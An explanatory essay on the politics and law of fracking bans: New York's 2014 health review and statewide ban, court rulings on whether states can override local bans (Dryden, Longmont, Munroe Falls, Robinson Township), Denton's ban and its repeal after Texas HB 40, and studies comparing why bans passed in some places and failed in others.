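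The department found fault with research on both sides. It rejected reports in which people near wells described their own rashes, coughs and nosebleeds, because those people had volunteered, their symptoms were common, and nobody had compared them with people living elsewhere. Two studies of births near wells conflicted. One linked wells to low birth weight but found no rise in birth defects, while the other linked wells to some birth defects but found no effect on weight. The department also discounted a study that found no increase in childhood cancer in Pennsylvania, because too little time had passed for cancers to appear.

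Most of the air studies were reassuring. In Texas, researchers had collected more than 4.6 million measurements over ten years and found no chemical above the state's short-term health limits. Samples from four other states showed eight chemicals above risk-based levels, but the investigators had not taken upwind samples for comparison. The department thought that study might have substantially overstated the cancer risk. It still did not treat the reassuring results as proof of safety, because none of those studies measured the combined effect of many pollution sources.

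The department concluded that nobody yet knew what harm fracking does to health, how likely the harm is, or whether regulation could prevent it, and that answers were years away. It did not claim to have shown that fracking makes people ill, though many newspapers reported that the state had found fracking dangerous. Fazio and Strell correct those reports and add that better studies could in principle lead New York to reverse its decision.

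DEC published its final environmental study in May 2015 and issued the formal ban, called a findings statement, on 29 June. NRDC's *It's Official—New York Bans Fracking* (2015) describes this as the last legal step. The ban covers only high-volume fracking.

### Was the evidence too thin?

Critics thought the state had banned an industry without solid evidence. The National Law Review, a legal publication, complained that DEC relied on vague claims about risks it had never measured. Fazio and Strell argue more specifically that the Health Department listed harms such as leaking wells and diesel fumes without examining whether DEC's proposed rules would have prevented them. Limits on truck idling, for instance, are routine on large construction projects.

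In a February 2012 assessment, which someone leaked to reporters in January 2013, health officials in the same department did not expect significant harm from routine fracking under DEC's proposed rules. DEC dismissed the assessment as "partial" and "outdated." The 2012 and 2014 positions conflict less than they seem to, because the assessment was about normal operations and many of the worries in 2014 were about accidents and faulty wells. But critics could fairly ask how much the science had changed in under three years, and DEC's final study does not settle that question. DEC wrote in the study that uncertainty had grown over time, and that it had removed "conclusory language" about safeguards from the earlier draft.

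Donald Siegel, an earth scientist at Syracuse University, told Griffin-Nolan (2014), in *Fracking Decision*, that water quality had been "a non-issue from the start" and that the decision was political. He was about to publish what he called the largest study of water quality near fracked wells, which he said would contradict the smaller studies that opponents often quoted. Siegel had advised oil and gas companies and appeared in advertisements for fracking, which is a reason to check his work carefully but does not make it wrong. However, "non-issue" is too strong, given the contamination hotspots that Shaheen and colleagues later found in Pennsylvania. Even if his study had found no water contamination, the questions about air and births would have remained open.

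The state mainly replied that it did not have to prove harm. According to the New York State Department of Environmental Conservation's *New York State Department of Health Completes Review of High-volume Hydraulic Fracturing* (2014), existing studies had raised concerns, and fracking should not proceed unless conclusive studies disproved them. Steingraber likewise argued that nobody had shown that fracking was safe or that any set of rules could make it safe.

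This puts a very heavy burden of proof on the industry. Scientists can rarely disprove a health concern conclusively, so a regulator who applied the same test everywhere would approve very little. The argument for using it here is that the gas would still be there if later research was reassuring, while a contaminated aquifer might stay contaminated. Landowners lost royalties as a result of that caution. In 2014, the decision depended mostly on who should bear the consequences of the uncertainty. Later research has given the caution some support, notably the birth studies that Aker and colleagues reviewed.

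### Why Cuomo chose a ban

Cuomo said he had simply followed the experts. But the evidence was uncertain enough to support either decision, and a governor who wanted to allow fracking could have cited the proposed safeguards. Observers have offered four compatible political and economic explanations for the ban.

Cuomo shifted in 2012 after campaigners pushed back, as we would expect if the movement changed his mind. The campaign also clearly led to the health review, which Martens said he ordered after meeting groups who were unhappy with DEC's treatment of health. The evidence that the campaign led to the ban itself is weaker. Riverkeeper recalls that activists spent the morning of 17 December preparing to picket Cuomo's January address, which they expected to favor fracking. He had evidently made no deal with them, though years of protest may still have influenced him.

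Zephyr Teachout, a law professor who opposed fracking, won about a third of the vote against Cuomo in the 2014 Democratic primary. Her campaign called the anti-fracking activists its best organized supporters. In an October interview, Cuomo still spoke dismissively of "the fracking people" who were upset that he wouldn't ban it, which suggests that the result had not frightened him into courting them. He announced the ban only after his re-election in November, when he no longer needed their votes to remain governor, though his interest in running for president still gave him some reason to please Democratic activists. According to Grist, people in New York politics widely believed that he was putting off the decision until after the election. That explains the timing but not the decision itself, since he could just as easily have approved drilling in December. A draft of Zucker's recommendation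 from before the primary would be evidence against Teachout's influence.

Heikkila and Weible also point to falling gas prices, along with New York's smaller shale resources and its lack of a large gas industry. Low prices probably did more to weaken opposition to a ban than to create support for one. They made a ban less costly and left its opponents with smaller economic benefits to promise from drilling. But if low prices had been the main reason for the ban, companies should have lost interest in the Marcellus generally, and they were still fracking widely in Pennsylvania. New York landowners also cared enough to be in court in 2014. Records of which leases companies tried to renew would show how much demand was left.

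The court ruling has the most direct support in the official record. In the summer of 2014, New York's highest court confirmed that towns could use zoning to exclude drilling. Martens cited the growing number of town bans when he announced his decision, and Cuomo said that local bans and other restrictions would leave hardly anywhere to frack. The New York State Department of Environmental Conservation's *Final Supplemental Generic Environmental Impact Statement* (2015) also states that the ruling would probably reduce the economic benefits of fracking.

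These are the reasons officials gave in public. The ruling could also have supported a compromise in which only willing towns allowed drilling, but DEC's staff objected because they expected drilling to intensify in those towns and related activity to spread into places that had refused. Internal plans from just before and after the ruling would show whether it changed the decision or only helped to justify it.

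The movement has the strongest claim to credit for the ban, mainly because of what it did before 2014. It helped keep the study open for years, during which the research grew, the court ruled for the towns and Cuomo won re-election. If Cuomo had had to decide in 2012, he might well have allowed the test wells.

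## When can a state cancel a city's fracking ban?

The New York towns whose bans Cuomo cited in December 2014 had already defended them in court. Cities in Colorado and West Virginia lost similar cases, and Texas legislators cancelled a ban before any judge ruled on it.

A state legislature can nearly always cancel a local ban by passing a law that clearly does so. The harder cases arise when state law doesn't say whether cities can ban fracking. Most oil and gas laws were written before anyone expected a city to vote against fracking, so judges had to work out what the legislators had intended, and who should win if they had never considered the question.

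### Three kinds of preemption

Justice Richard Gabriel set out three forms of preemption in the Colorado Supreme Court's *City of Longmont v. Colo. Oil and Gas Ass'n* (2016). Other states use similar categories, sometimes under different names.

Express preemption is the simplest way for a state to cancel a city's fracking ban. The legislature passes a law that clearly says local governments may not act on a subject, and a judge only has to decide what the law covers.

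Preemption is implied when the state's law has no such sentence, but its language, scope and purpose show that legislators meant only the state to regulate the entire field. State rules on part of an activity are not enough to show this. A state law on well casing, for example, does not by itself stop cities from regulating noise.

Operational conflict arises when the legislature has left room for local rules, but a particular local rule interferes with the state's. Colorado judges ask whether the local rule would "materially impede or destroy a state interest." A city rule that forbids something state law authorizes always fails this test. This form gives judges the most discretion, because they have to decide what the state's interest is and how much a local rule may obstruct it.

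Suppose a city adopts a one-line ordinance: no fracking within city limits. Its chances depend on the state.

### New York asks where, not how

Dryden and Middlefield are rural towns in upstate New York that had no gas industry. Norse Energy's predecessors began leasing land in Dryden in 2006, and a company called Cooperstown Holstein signed two leases in Middlefield in 2007. In 2011 both town boards unanimously amended their zoning to ban all oil and gas wells. The two companies sued.

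The companies appeared to have a strong case. Since 1981, New York's oil and gas law had contained a clause overriding local laws "relating to the regulation of the oil, gas and solution mining industries," with exceptions for local roads and property taxes. They argued that a law forbidding an industry relates to its regulation.

On 30 June 2014 the New York Court of Appeals, the state's highest court, ruled 5 to 2 for the towns in *Matter of Wallach v Town of Dryden*. Judge Victoria Graffeo's majority opinion relied on a 1987 case about a gravel mine. The court had then read a similar clause as overriding local rules on how a mine operates, but not zoning rules on where a mine may be. Graffeo applied the same distinction to gas drilling.

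The companies replied that if the clause covered only operations, legislators would have had no reason to exempt roads and taxes. Graffeo disagreed, because limits on truck trips and taxes on production both affect how a gas company operates. She also pointed out that when New York's legislators wanted to override zoning, they did so explicitly, as they had for hazardous-waste sites, group homes and casinos, and they had usually given local people some other way to be heard.

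Judge Eugene Pigott dissented, arguing that the towns had banned a whole industry under the pretext of zoning, and that banning an industry regulates it. This is a reasonable objection, since a town that bans an industry everywhere has not really chosen a location for it. But the court had already rejected a version of it in 1996, when it let a town remove mining from all its zones. Pigott tried to distinguish that case by pointing to the detail in the new ordinances, which banned equipment and storage as well as wells.

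The one-line ordinance would be less secure in New York than the towns' zoning was. Fracking is a method, so a town that allowed gas wells but forbade companies to fracture them would come close to telling the industry how to operate. Dryden and Middlefield avoided this problem by excluding the industry altogether. French legislators had done the opposite in 2011, banning the technique because they thought that was legally safer than banning the gas. A trial judge did strike down one Dryden provision, which declared state and federal drilling permits invalid.

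Kirchner and Holland note in *New York Court of Appeals Upholds Local Zoning Restrictions* that the towns' victory depended on state law at the time. Graffeo wrote that nobody disputed the legislature's right to take away the towns' power to ban fracking.

### Colorado asks whether the ban gets in the way

Longmont's 2012 charter amendment resembled the imagined ordinance. It banned fracking within the city, along with the disposal of fracking waste and its storage in open pits. The Colorado Oil and Gas Association, an industry group, sued that year. A local drilling company and the state regulator, the Colorado Oil and Gas Conservation Commission, joined the suit.

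In 1992 the Colorado Supreme Court had struck down Greeley's ban on all drilling in the city. Longmont's defenders argued that this precedent didn't apply because technology had changed and companies could produce oil and gas without fracking. Gabriel answered that companies now fracked virtually every well in Colorado.

Under Colorado's constitution, an ordinance of a home-rule city such as Longmont overrides a conflicting state law on purely local matters, so the court first had to decide whether fracking was local. Longmont's power over zoning suggested that it was. However, oil and gas pools extend past city limits, and a ban could raise costs and reduce royalties for people outside. Gabriel also worried that one ban would encourage others until fracking was in effect banned statewide. On that reasoning, a popular local campaign weakens its own legal case, because each new ban makes the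 matter look less local. The court decided that fracking was a matter of "mixed state and local concern," so state law would override Longmont's ban if the two conflicted.

The court then considered the three forms of preemption. Nobody claimed that the legislature had expressly forbidden local rules on fracking. The industry claimed implied preemption, but the court rejected this because legislators had recognized that cities could regulate land use around wells. The court also refused to give the commission exclusive control over the technical side of drilling. These rulings were useful to other cities, although Longmont still lost.

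Longmont lost because its ban was in operational conflict with state law. Colorado's law aimed to let each oil or gas pool produce at its "maximum efficient rate," subject to limits such as protecting health and the environment. The commission had issued detailed rules on fracking, from reporting chemicals to locating waste pits. A company could obey all of them and still not be allowed to frack in Longmont, so the ban made the state's rules pointless there. On 2 May 2016 the court declared the ban invalid.

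Both states had laws against the "waste" of oil and gas, but their courts interpreted the word differently. The New York court took it to mean inefficient drilling, so a town that allowed no drilling wasted nothing. The Colorado court said recoverable oil and gas left under Longmont could count as waste. But how each court treated the legislature's silence on local bans mattered more to the outcome. New York's court would override zoning only if the legislature had clearly told it to, while Colorado's needed only to find that the ban obstructed the state's goals.

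Under the Colorado approach, courts also did not consider evidence about harm. Longmont's defenders asked for a trial on questions such as whether fracking could be safe in the city. Gabriel said the answers would make no difference, because the court only had to compare the text of the city's rules with the state's. Health research therefore could not help a Colorado city keep its ban, although it had helped New York officials justify a statewide one a year and a half earlier.

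The Colorado Supreme Court ruled against Fort Collins on the same day, in *City of Fort Collins v. Colo. Oil and Gas Ass'n* (2016). Voters there had approved a five-year moratorium in November 2013 so that the city could study the effects of fracking on health and property values. The city called the moratorium a temporary "time-out" that kept things as they were. Gabriel disagreed, reasoning that fracking was already normal practice in Colorado, so stopping it changed things a great deal, and that five years was too long for a time-out. He contrasted it with a ten-month halt on casino development in an earlier Colorado case. The court left open whether a city could impose a much shorter moratorium on fracking.

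The Federalist Society's *Colorado Supreme Court Strikes Down Local Fracking Bans* (2016) reports that both decisions were unanimous and says little immediate effect was expected because oil prices were low. The trial judge had ruled against Longmont's ban but suspended the order while the city appealed, so the ban stayed in force for about three and a half years.

### Ohio and West Virginia

Ohio's leading case was about local drilling rules much milder than a ban. In 2011 Beck Energy got a state permit, with 67 conditions, to drill a well in the city of Munroe Falls. Soon after work began, the city ordered the company to stop because it had not followed local rules, which required a zoning certificate, an $800 fee, a $2,000 deposit and a public hearing.

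In 2004, Ohio legislators gave a state agency "sole and exclusive authority" over the permitting, location and spacing of wells. In *State ex rel. Morrison v. Beck Energy Corp* (2015), the city argued, much as Dryden and Middlefield had, that its rules dealt with zoning while the state's dealt with technical matters. Justice Judith French of the Ohio Supreme Court called this distinction "fanciful." Ohio's statute covered the location of wells as well as their operation, which weakened the argument that had worked in New York. French also found a direct conflict, because the state had allowed Beck to drill and the city had told it to stop.

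The one-line ordinance would almost certainly fail in Ohio, where a city cannot even add an $800 fee to a state permit. The outlook for ordinary zoning was less clear, because the Ohio Supreme Court divided 4 to 3 in February 2015. Jones Day's *Ohio Supreme Court Strikes Down a Municipality's Efforts to Regulate Oil* (2015) points out that only three justices signed the lead opinion, while a fourth agreed with the outcome, and suggests that more traditional zoning limits on drilling might still survive.

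Much earlier, in June 2011, the city council of Morgantown, West Virginia, banned fracking in the city and within a mile of its borders, after Northeast Natural Energy had obtained state permits for wells nearby. The company sued, and in August a county judge struck down the ban in *Northeast Natural Energy v. City of Morgantown*. She ruled that the state's environmental agency had complete control over oil and gas, with no exception for cities. This is implied preemption, the argument that Colorado's highest court later rejected. But a trial judge's decision carries less weight than the rulings of the state supreme courts.

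### Pennsylvania protects zoning from the legislature

In 2012 Pennsylvania passed Act 13, which explicitly required local governments to allow oil and gas operations in every type of zone, including residential ones. Seven municipalities, an environmental group and a doctor were among those who challenged it in *Robinson Township v. Commonwealth of Pennsylvania*. The Pennsylvania Supreme Court struck down that requirement by 4 to 2 on 19 December 2013, as Ballard Spahr reports in *Pa. Supreme Court Rules Key Oil and Gas Law Unconstitutional*.

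Three justices in the majority based their decision on the state constitution's Environmental Rights Amendment, according to the Environmental Law Reporter's *Robinson Township v. Commonwealth* (2013). The amendment gives people a right to clean air and pure water and makes the state a trustee of its public natural resources. Bricker Graydon's *Pennsylvania Supreme Court holds key provisions of Act 13 unconstitutional* reports the court's reasoning that a single statewide zoning rule could not protect the environment everywhere, because Pennsylvania's landscape varies so much, and would burden some communities much more heavily than others.

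The court ruled on Act 13 again in September 2016. It stopped a state commission from declaring local drilling ordinances invalid or withholding drilling fees from the municipalities that passed them, according to *Act 13*, an account by the Delaware Riverkeeper Network, one of the plaintiffs.

Few cities elsewhere could copy this victory. Longmont's defenders tried, relying on a clause in Colorado's constitution about the right to safety and happiness. Gabriel replied that Pennsylvania's amendment was unusual, and that under the defenders' reading of Colorado's clause, no state law could ever override a local rule that claimed to protect safety. The Pennsylvania justices stopped the state from forcing wells into every zone, so a town can still confine them to an industrial area, but the case did not establish that a town could ban fracking entirely. Pennsylvania judges also generally expect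 a municipality to justify zoning out a lawful business altogether, so the one-line ordinance could be challenged on that ground.

### How Denton banned fracking

Denton is a university city of about 123,000 people on the Barnett shale, northwest of Dallas. It was the first city in Texas to ban fracking. Some law firms' websites call it the first in the country, but Longmont's voters had passed a ban two years earlier.

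Unlike residents of Dryden, people in Denton had lived with gas wells for years. The Texas Tribune's *Dissecting Denton* (2014) counted 277 in the city and traced the campaign to 2009, when a company wanted to drill across the street from a park and a hospital. Cathy McMullen, a nurse who had just moved to Denton to get away from drilling in the next county, joined neighbors in asking the city to move the site. The council feared a lawsuit and let the company go ahead.

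McMullen's group then spent several years pressing for stricter rules. In 2013 the council raised the minimum distance between drilling sites and homes from 1,000 to 1,200 feet. This changed little, because the city had issued some permits with no end date, and EagleRidge Energy used them to drill as close as 200 feet to houses. The city sued EagleRidge but dropped the case when a judge refused to stop the drilling while the case was pending. That same year, one of the company's wells blew out and released benzene, forcing residents to evacuate.

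The activists turned to a ban as a last resort. They collected nearly 2,000 signatures, enough to put it on the ballot. Opponents of the ban, funded almost entirely by energy companies, raised more than $700,000, over ten times as much as its supporters. On 4 November 2014, voters approved the ban by 59 to 41 percent, as *Denton Fracking Ban Passes, But for How Long?* (2014) reports.

According to the Texas Tribune, the ban would have passed by 412 votes even without voters under 30, although industry spokesmen blamed the city's students for the result. Eleven of the 33 largest precincts voted for both the ban and Greg Abbott, the Republican candidate for governor. Few residents owned any of the minerals under Denton, which probably helped the campaign because most voters had no royalties to lose. Energy companies and other large corporations held about 80% of the minerals' value.

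### The lawsuits

The Texas General Land Office, which manages the state's mineral rights, sued in Travis County at 7:51 the next morning. At 10:20, the Texas Oil and Gas Association announced its own suit, in Denton (Heinkel-Wolfe, 2014, *Lawsuits follow fracking outcome*).

Both argued that state law overrode the ban and that the ban effectively confiscated people's minerals. The Texas Supreme Court had already described production from the Barnett shale as entirely dependent on fracking, so they considered a fracking ban to be a drilling ban. The land commissioner also said the ban would hurt schoolchildren, because state royalties support public schools. That claim was exaggerated, since the state's minerals in Denton were worth $45,000 and the school fund held $37.7 billion.

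The city had a serious defense. The legislature had given most Texas cities the power to regulate the "exploration and development of mineral interests," and some lawyers thought companies could reach Denton's gas with wells drilled from outside the city. But even if the city had won, mineral owners would probably have sued it for tens of millions of dollars in compensation.

The ban took effect in early December. Existing wells could keep producing, but companies could not fracture them again, so output would have declined. The Railroad Commission, which regulates oil and gas in Texas, said it would keep issuing drilling permits in the city. No court ruled on whether the voters had exceeded their powers, because the legislature acted first.

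### House Bill 40

In March 2015 Drew Darby, a Republican who chaired the state House's energy committee, filed a bill to put oil and gas under the state's exclusive control. The House passed it by 125 to 20 and the Senate by 24 to 7. Abbott, now governor, signed it on 18 May. The law took effect at once because more than two-thirds of each chamber had voted for it.

The Texas Legislature's *H.B. No. 40* is a clear case of express preemption. It stops cities from banning, limiting or otherwise regulating an oil and gas operation, and it names fracking as one. A local rule survives only if it passes all four parts of a test:

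- It regulates only activity at or above the surface, such as traffic, noise, lights, fire response or reasonable distances between wells and buildings.
- It is "commercially reasonable," meaning that a sensible operator could still develop the oil and gas fully and economically.
- It does not effectively prohibit an operation by such an operator.
- No other state or federal law overrides it.

A rule normally counts as commercially reasonable if it has been in force for at least five years and drilling has continued under it. This gives some protection to older rules that the industry has accepted, but not to bans that have stopped drilling.

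The law's preamble also states that earlier laws already implicitly preempted local rules. Opponents said Texas courts had routinely held otherwise, according to the House Research Organization's *HB 40* (2015), an official summary of both sides' arguments. They feared the statement could influence lawsuits over older ordinances. The legislature would have had little need for a new law if the earlier law had been as clear as the preamble claimed.

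On 1 June Vantage Energy became the first company to resume fracking in Denton, as The Texas Tribune reported in *Denton Repeals Fracking Ban* (2015). Police arrested protesters, including a 92-year-old woman, at the entrance to a Vantage site. Two weeks later the Land Office and the oil and gas association rewrote their lawsuits to rely on House Bill 40, according to The Rural Blog's *Denton, Texas officials repeal fracking ban* (2015). The council voted 6 to 1 the following night to repeal the ban.

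Council members called this a "strategic repeal" that would weaken the lawsuits, as CBS News reported in *Denton Leaders Repeal Voter-Approved Fracking Ban* (2015). Some of the activists who had won the ban also supported repeal. Deborah Goldberg, a lawyer at the environmental group Earthjustice who had helped defend Denton, wanted to challenge the new law but thought a total ban was too severe for a good test case. She told KERA News, in *What's Next for Local Drilling Bans in Texas?* (2015), that a city with milder rules would have a better chance.

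### Did the law remove more than the ban?

Critics of House Bill 40 complained that legislators had used an unpopular ban to take away powers that Texas cities had exercised for decades. One critic, Scott Anderson of the Environmental Defense Fund, had spent 25 years as an oil lobbyist and had helped cities write drilling ordinances. He told Hart Energy, in *Texas Legislation Ends Municipalities' Say Fracking Bans*, that the law overturned thousands of local provisions dating back to at least the 1930s. Many had made drilling inside cities possible by making it safer.

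The number of places affected depends on which restrictions are counted. The Texas Municipal League, which represents cities, found about 30 towns with general bans on drilling. According to CBS News, the league also counted about 60 with some limit on drilling or fracking, while a group of mayors and city officials told legislators that 300 cities had ordinances limiting drilling. Bastrop's drilling ban, in place since 2007, had attracted little notice. The league's president advised towns with no drilling nearby to leave their bans in place, but warned that they would probably have to allow drilling if a company found a willing landowner.

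The industry answered that cities kept the rules that mattered most to residents. TXOGA's *House Bill 40* (2015), the oil and gas association's own explanation of the law, lists rules on traffic, noise and distance from buildings. Supporters added that most of what the law removed duplicated state rules.

The text of the law supports the critics on underground rules. Their examples included requirements to bury saltwater pipelines deep enough to protect city infrastructure, and to fit shut-off valves below the surface in hurricane areas. Such rules fail the first part of the test, even if they are sensible and the city has had them for years. The critics also argued that almost any distance rule would fail because it prohibits drilling near a house. This is less convincing, since the law expressly allows reasonable distances. But a city would have to defend its rule in court as "reasonable"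 and "commercially reasonable". Denton's mayor, Chris Watts, said that most towns could not afford that fight. A company with more money might therefore get a valid rule withdrawn just by threatening to sue.

### Uniform rules or local control

Supporters of preemption in Texas and Colorado made two main arguments. The first was that state agencies have engineers who understand wells, while most city halls don't. Christi Craddick, who chaired the Texas Railroad Commission, said, "I'm the expert on oil and gas." The second was that rules should be uniform, because a horizontal well can pass under several towns and a company cannot build one well to conflicting standards.

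This is a good argument against fifty different rules on casing and cement, but a weaker one against a ban, because a company only needs to know where it cannot work and does not have to redesign its wells. The New York court similarly said that zoning determines where drilling may happen, while state rules govern how companies space their wells there.

Property rights are a stronger argument against bans, because someone who owns gas under Denton cannot move it, while a factory owner can build in another town. Abbott defended the law as protection for owners against the "heavy hand of local regulation" (Office of the Texas Governor, *Governor Abbott Signs HB 40 Into Law*, 2015). Most of the owners were companies, but some were individuals. Bobby Jones, a rancher whose family had owned land in Denton for seven generations, used his royalties to pay for his mother's retirement.

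Opponents of preemption replied that homeowners also have property to protect, and that trucks, noise and fumes lower its value. They thought residents could put more pressure on a council than on a distant state agency, and they considered the Texas regulators weak. The state had set some fines 30 years earlier and never raised them for inflation. If a ban took someone's minerals, existing law already required the city to pay the owner.

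Compensating mineral owners would make a ban fair to them, but too expensive for most cities. All the minerals under Denton were appraised at about $88 million, and few cities would vote to buy even part of that. When a state preempts a ban, mineral owners can drill without paying neighbors for most of what those neighbors lose. Texas legislators could have tried to divide the losses, for example by keeping wells farther from houses and compensating owners whose gas became unreachable. Instead, they settled almost everything below ground in the owners' favor.

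### What happened in Colorado after the bans fell

The 2016 rulings left Colorado campaigners with one obvious option: changing state law. In 2018 they put Proposition 112 on the statewide ballot. It would have kept new wells at least 2,500 feet from homes, schools and places such as playgrounds and streams. The existing limits were 500 feet for homes and 1,000 feet for schools.

The state's regulator estimated that the proposition would put about 85% of non-federal land off limits to new wells, though it was not called a ban. Supporters replied that horizontal wells could reach some of the oil and gas from farther away. The industry spent many times more than they did, and about 55% of voters rejected the measure in November.

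The same election gave Democrats control of the state senate as well as the house and made Jared Polis governor. As a congressman, Polis had filed a brief in the Fort Collins case. He opposed Proposition 112 but supported giving local governments more say. In April 2019 he signed Senate Bill 19-181, which changed the two parts of state law that had defeated Longmont's ban. It required the state's commission to regulate oil and gas in a way that protects health and the environment, where earlier law had required it to foster development. New York's legislators had made a similar change in 1978, which the Dryden judges mentioned. The Colorado law also gave cities and counties explicit power over where wells go and how they affect the surface, and let them set stricter rules than the state's. Those rules had to be reasonable, and the law did not expressly allow a city to ban fracking.

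In November 2020 the commission used its new instructions to require new well sites to be at least 2,000 feet from homes and schools, with exceptions. Voters had rejected a 2,500-foot requirement two years earlier.

The overturned bans probably contributed to these rules. They had made local control a statewide issue, and legislators could see from the 2016 rulings which parts of the law to change. A fatal accident also contributed. In April 2017, gas leaking from a cut pipeline near a well blew up a house in Firestone and killed two men, which made the distance between wells and homes a much more urgent issue. Republicans opposed the 2019 bill, so it would probably have failed if they had kept the state senate. Control of the Texas legislature did not change, and it responded to Denton's ban with a law that left every city with less power over drilling than before.

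## Why did bans win in some places and fail in others?

Party control helps explain why Colorado and Texas reacted so differently to their cities' bans, but neither state passed a ban of its own. Both had large oil and gas industries long before anyone campaigned against fracking, while New York and France did not. This difference fits the outcomes better than any other single explanation. No American state with large shale production has banned fracking. But Poland had a small industry and did not ban fracking, and Denton voted for a ban despite having 277 wells inside the city.

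In the table, "expected gas" means what people thought the rock held when officials or voters made their decision.

| Place | Existing production | Mineral ownership | Expected gas | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vermont | None | Private | None | State ban, 2012 |
| Maryland | No shale wells | Mostly private | Edge of the Marcellus, in the far west | State ban, 2017 |
| New York | Older wells, no large-scale fracking | Mostly private | Large, best near the Pennsylvania border | State ban, announced 2014 |
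| Pennsylvania | Heavy | Mostly private | Very large | No state ban |
| Texas | Heavy | Mostly private | Very large | No state ban; state law overrides city bans |
| Denton, Texas | 277 wells | Private, mostly companies | Already producing | City ban 2014, repealed 2015 |
| Colorado | Heavy | Private and federal | Large | No state ban; court struck down city bans |
| France | A little conventional oil and gas | No private owners; state grants licenses | Among the largest in Europe, untested | National ban, 2011 |
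| Bulgaria | Very little | Public | Promising, untested | National ban, 2012 |
| Poland | Some conventional gas | Public | Among the largest in Europe | No ban; government promoted drilling |

Vermont, the first American state to ban fracking, gave up the least because it had no shale gas or oil. Dokshin (2017) calls its ban "entirely symbolic" in *Fuel for Debate*, a set of studies of the New York conflict.

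The Marcellus shale runs under Maryland's two westernmost counties, so a ban meant giving up some gas. The governor ordered a study in 2011, and the state issued no fracking permits while it was under way. Legislators passed a moratorium in 2015, and in April 2017 Larry Hogan, a Republican governor, signed a permanent ban. Maryland banned fracking in much the same way as New York, except that its legislature voted for the ban.

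Comparing ten hand-picked cases can't separate one cause from another, especially between Europe and the United States. Reiner (2018) calls the case against fracking in Europe "overdetermined." European shale is deeper and the deposits are smaller, regulation is stricter, landowners don't own the gas, and Europe lacks the small drilling firms and plentiful rigs that drove the American boom. Any of these could have held the industry back. Comparisons within New York are more useful because its towns shared a governor, state law and rules on who owns the gas.

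### The towns closest to the wells

Dokshin followed all 994 of New York's towns and cities from March 2010 to July 2013, during which time 164 of them passed a ban or moratorium. He measured how far each was from the nearest site where a company had applied to drill a large-scale fracking well.

The places that faced the most drilling rarely banned it. Only three of the 65 municipalities within ten miles of a proposed well passed an ordinance, which is under 5%, compared with 16.5% for the whole state. The likelihood of passing one rose with distance from a proposed well, peaked at about 40 miles and then fell.

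Dokshin argues that fear of fracking spread much farther than hope of making money from it. People across upstate New York worried about water and trucks, but only those above the best shale could expect a company to lease their land. Data on landowner coalitions, which formed to bargain with gas companies, support this explanation. Towns in counties with a coalition were about half as likely to pass an ordinance as similar towns in counties without one.

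Opponents had organized near the proposed wells too, but they lost. From a list of 245 municipalities where residents had lobbied for a ban, Dokshin found that such campaigns were just as likely close to the wells as 40 miles away. Boards near the wells that did pass ordinances were often divided. Dokshin found voting records for 12 ordinances passed within 20 miles of a proposed well, and seven had drawn dissenting votes. Statewide, 85% of ordinances passed unanimously.

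He also looked at who spoke at the hearings in one heavily leased town. Of 95 speakers, 21 supported fracking. The median supporter owned 86.8 acres and the median opponent 2.6 acres.

These are associations. Dokshin allowed for party, rural location and income-related factors such as education and unemployment, but landowners may have formed coalitions where people already favored drilling. The acreage figures come from a single town. Still, the pattern is hard to explain if royalties made no difference. It doesn't show that most people near the shale wanted wells, and Siena's July 2014 poll found the opposite across the wider region. Landowners with a lot to gain may have had more influence over a small town board.

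*No Fracking Way* (Cecot 2018) studied New York towns from 2010 to 2013 and analyzed permanent bans separately from moratoria, whereas Dokshin had combined the two. More than 50 towns had passed bans and more than 120 moratoria. Bans were more likely where more people relied on private water wells and where livestock used more water, so those towns seem to have been responding to a real vulnerability. The best predictor of a moratorium was the county's recycling rate, and Cecot suggests many moratoria were symbolic gestures by environmentally minded places.

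Both authors found that a history of drilling made restrictions less likely. In Dokshin's data, municipalities with at least 500 old oil or gas wells within ten miles passed ordinances at about a fifth the rate of otherwise similar places. Many of those wells dated from long before the shale boom, so current jobs and royalties may not fully explain the difference. People who had grown up around wells may also have found them less alarming.

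Denton is the obvious exception, because experience with drilling turned its residents against it. But few of them owned the mineral rights, and in that respect Denton fits Dokshin's account quite well.

Royalties explain much less about the decisions of states and countries. Landowners in France, Bulgaria and Poland could not expect royalties for gas under their land, yet France and Bulgaria banned fracking while Poland promoted it. New York and Pennsylvania both have private mineral owners, but only New York passed a ban. Landowners could be decisive in a rural New York town, but the state's main landowner coalition claimed 70,000 members in a population of more than 19 million.

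### What *Gasland* did for the movement

The 2010 film *Gasland* made fracking a national issue in the United States. Its director, Josh Fox, visited people living near gas wells and filmed them setting their tap water on fire. In *No Fracking Way!* (2015), Vasi, Walker and colleagues tried to measure the film's effect, first nationally and then town by town.

Nationally, they tracked Google searches, Twitter messages and newspaper articles. When the cable channel HBO showed "Gasland" in June 2010, searches for the film's title overtook searches for "fracking." More than half of the newspaper articles that mentioned fracking that month also mentioned the film. Attention rose again around its Oscar nomination early in 2011. The timing makes it very likely that the film spread awareness, although the BP oil spill in the Gulf of Mexico also drew attention to drilling in the summer of 2010.

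For the local study, the researchers followed 3,322 cities and towns in New York, Pennsylvania, Ohio and West Virginia, day by day, from July 2010 to May 2013. Fox gave them a list of screenings, and they used an activist website's calendar to find anti-fracking events, which ranged from street protests to library debates. In the two months after a screening within five miles, the rate of such events was about 45% higher than it would otherwise have been. Over four months the increase was about 19%.

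Places with more events were in turn more likely to pass a ban. Vasi and colleagues conclude that the film led to bans indirectly, by getting people to organize. Their evidence is that the link between screenings and bans was no longer statistically significant once they accounted for the number of events. But the estimate shrank by only about a fifth and barely missed the usual cutoff for significance, so the events did not explain most of the link.

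A more basic problem is that nobody assigned the screenings at random. A town with a busy anti-fracking group was more likely to book the film. The researchers compared similar towns with and without screenings and still found more events in the two months after a screening. That comparison helps, but it can't rule out that a group had already planned both a screening and a rally for the same spring. The study gives fairly good evidence that *Gasland* caused some local organizing, but it shows only an association between the film and the bans.

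Chailleux and Moyson also credit the film's wide distribution in France and effective organizing for the 2011 ban. Kadar (2014), in a master's thesis comparing France with Poland, calls the anti-fracking movement the most important force behind the French decision. Neither study can show what would have happened without the film or the movement, but the French protests clearly came before the politicians changed their minds.

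However, a strong movement was not enough to win a state ban. In data from Vasi and colleagues, Pennsylvania towns were clearly more likely to hold anti-fracking events than towns in West Virginia, the baseline state, while New York towns were not distinguishable from that baseline. The event data came from one website's calendar, which may have covered Pennsylvania better, but Pennsylvania still had plenty of protest and no state ban.

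*Fractured politics?* (Van de Graaf, Haesebrouck and Debaere, 2018), the best comparison of European countries, found that public concern was sufficient for restrictive regulation, meaning that countries with a high level of concern consistently had restrictive rules. The study compared 16 members of the European Union using qualitative comparative analysis. In this method, researchers classify each country by whether conditions such as high public concern are present, then look for conditions or combinations that consistently occur with the outcome.

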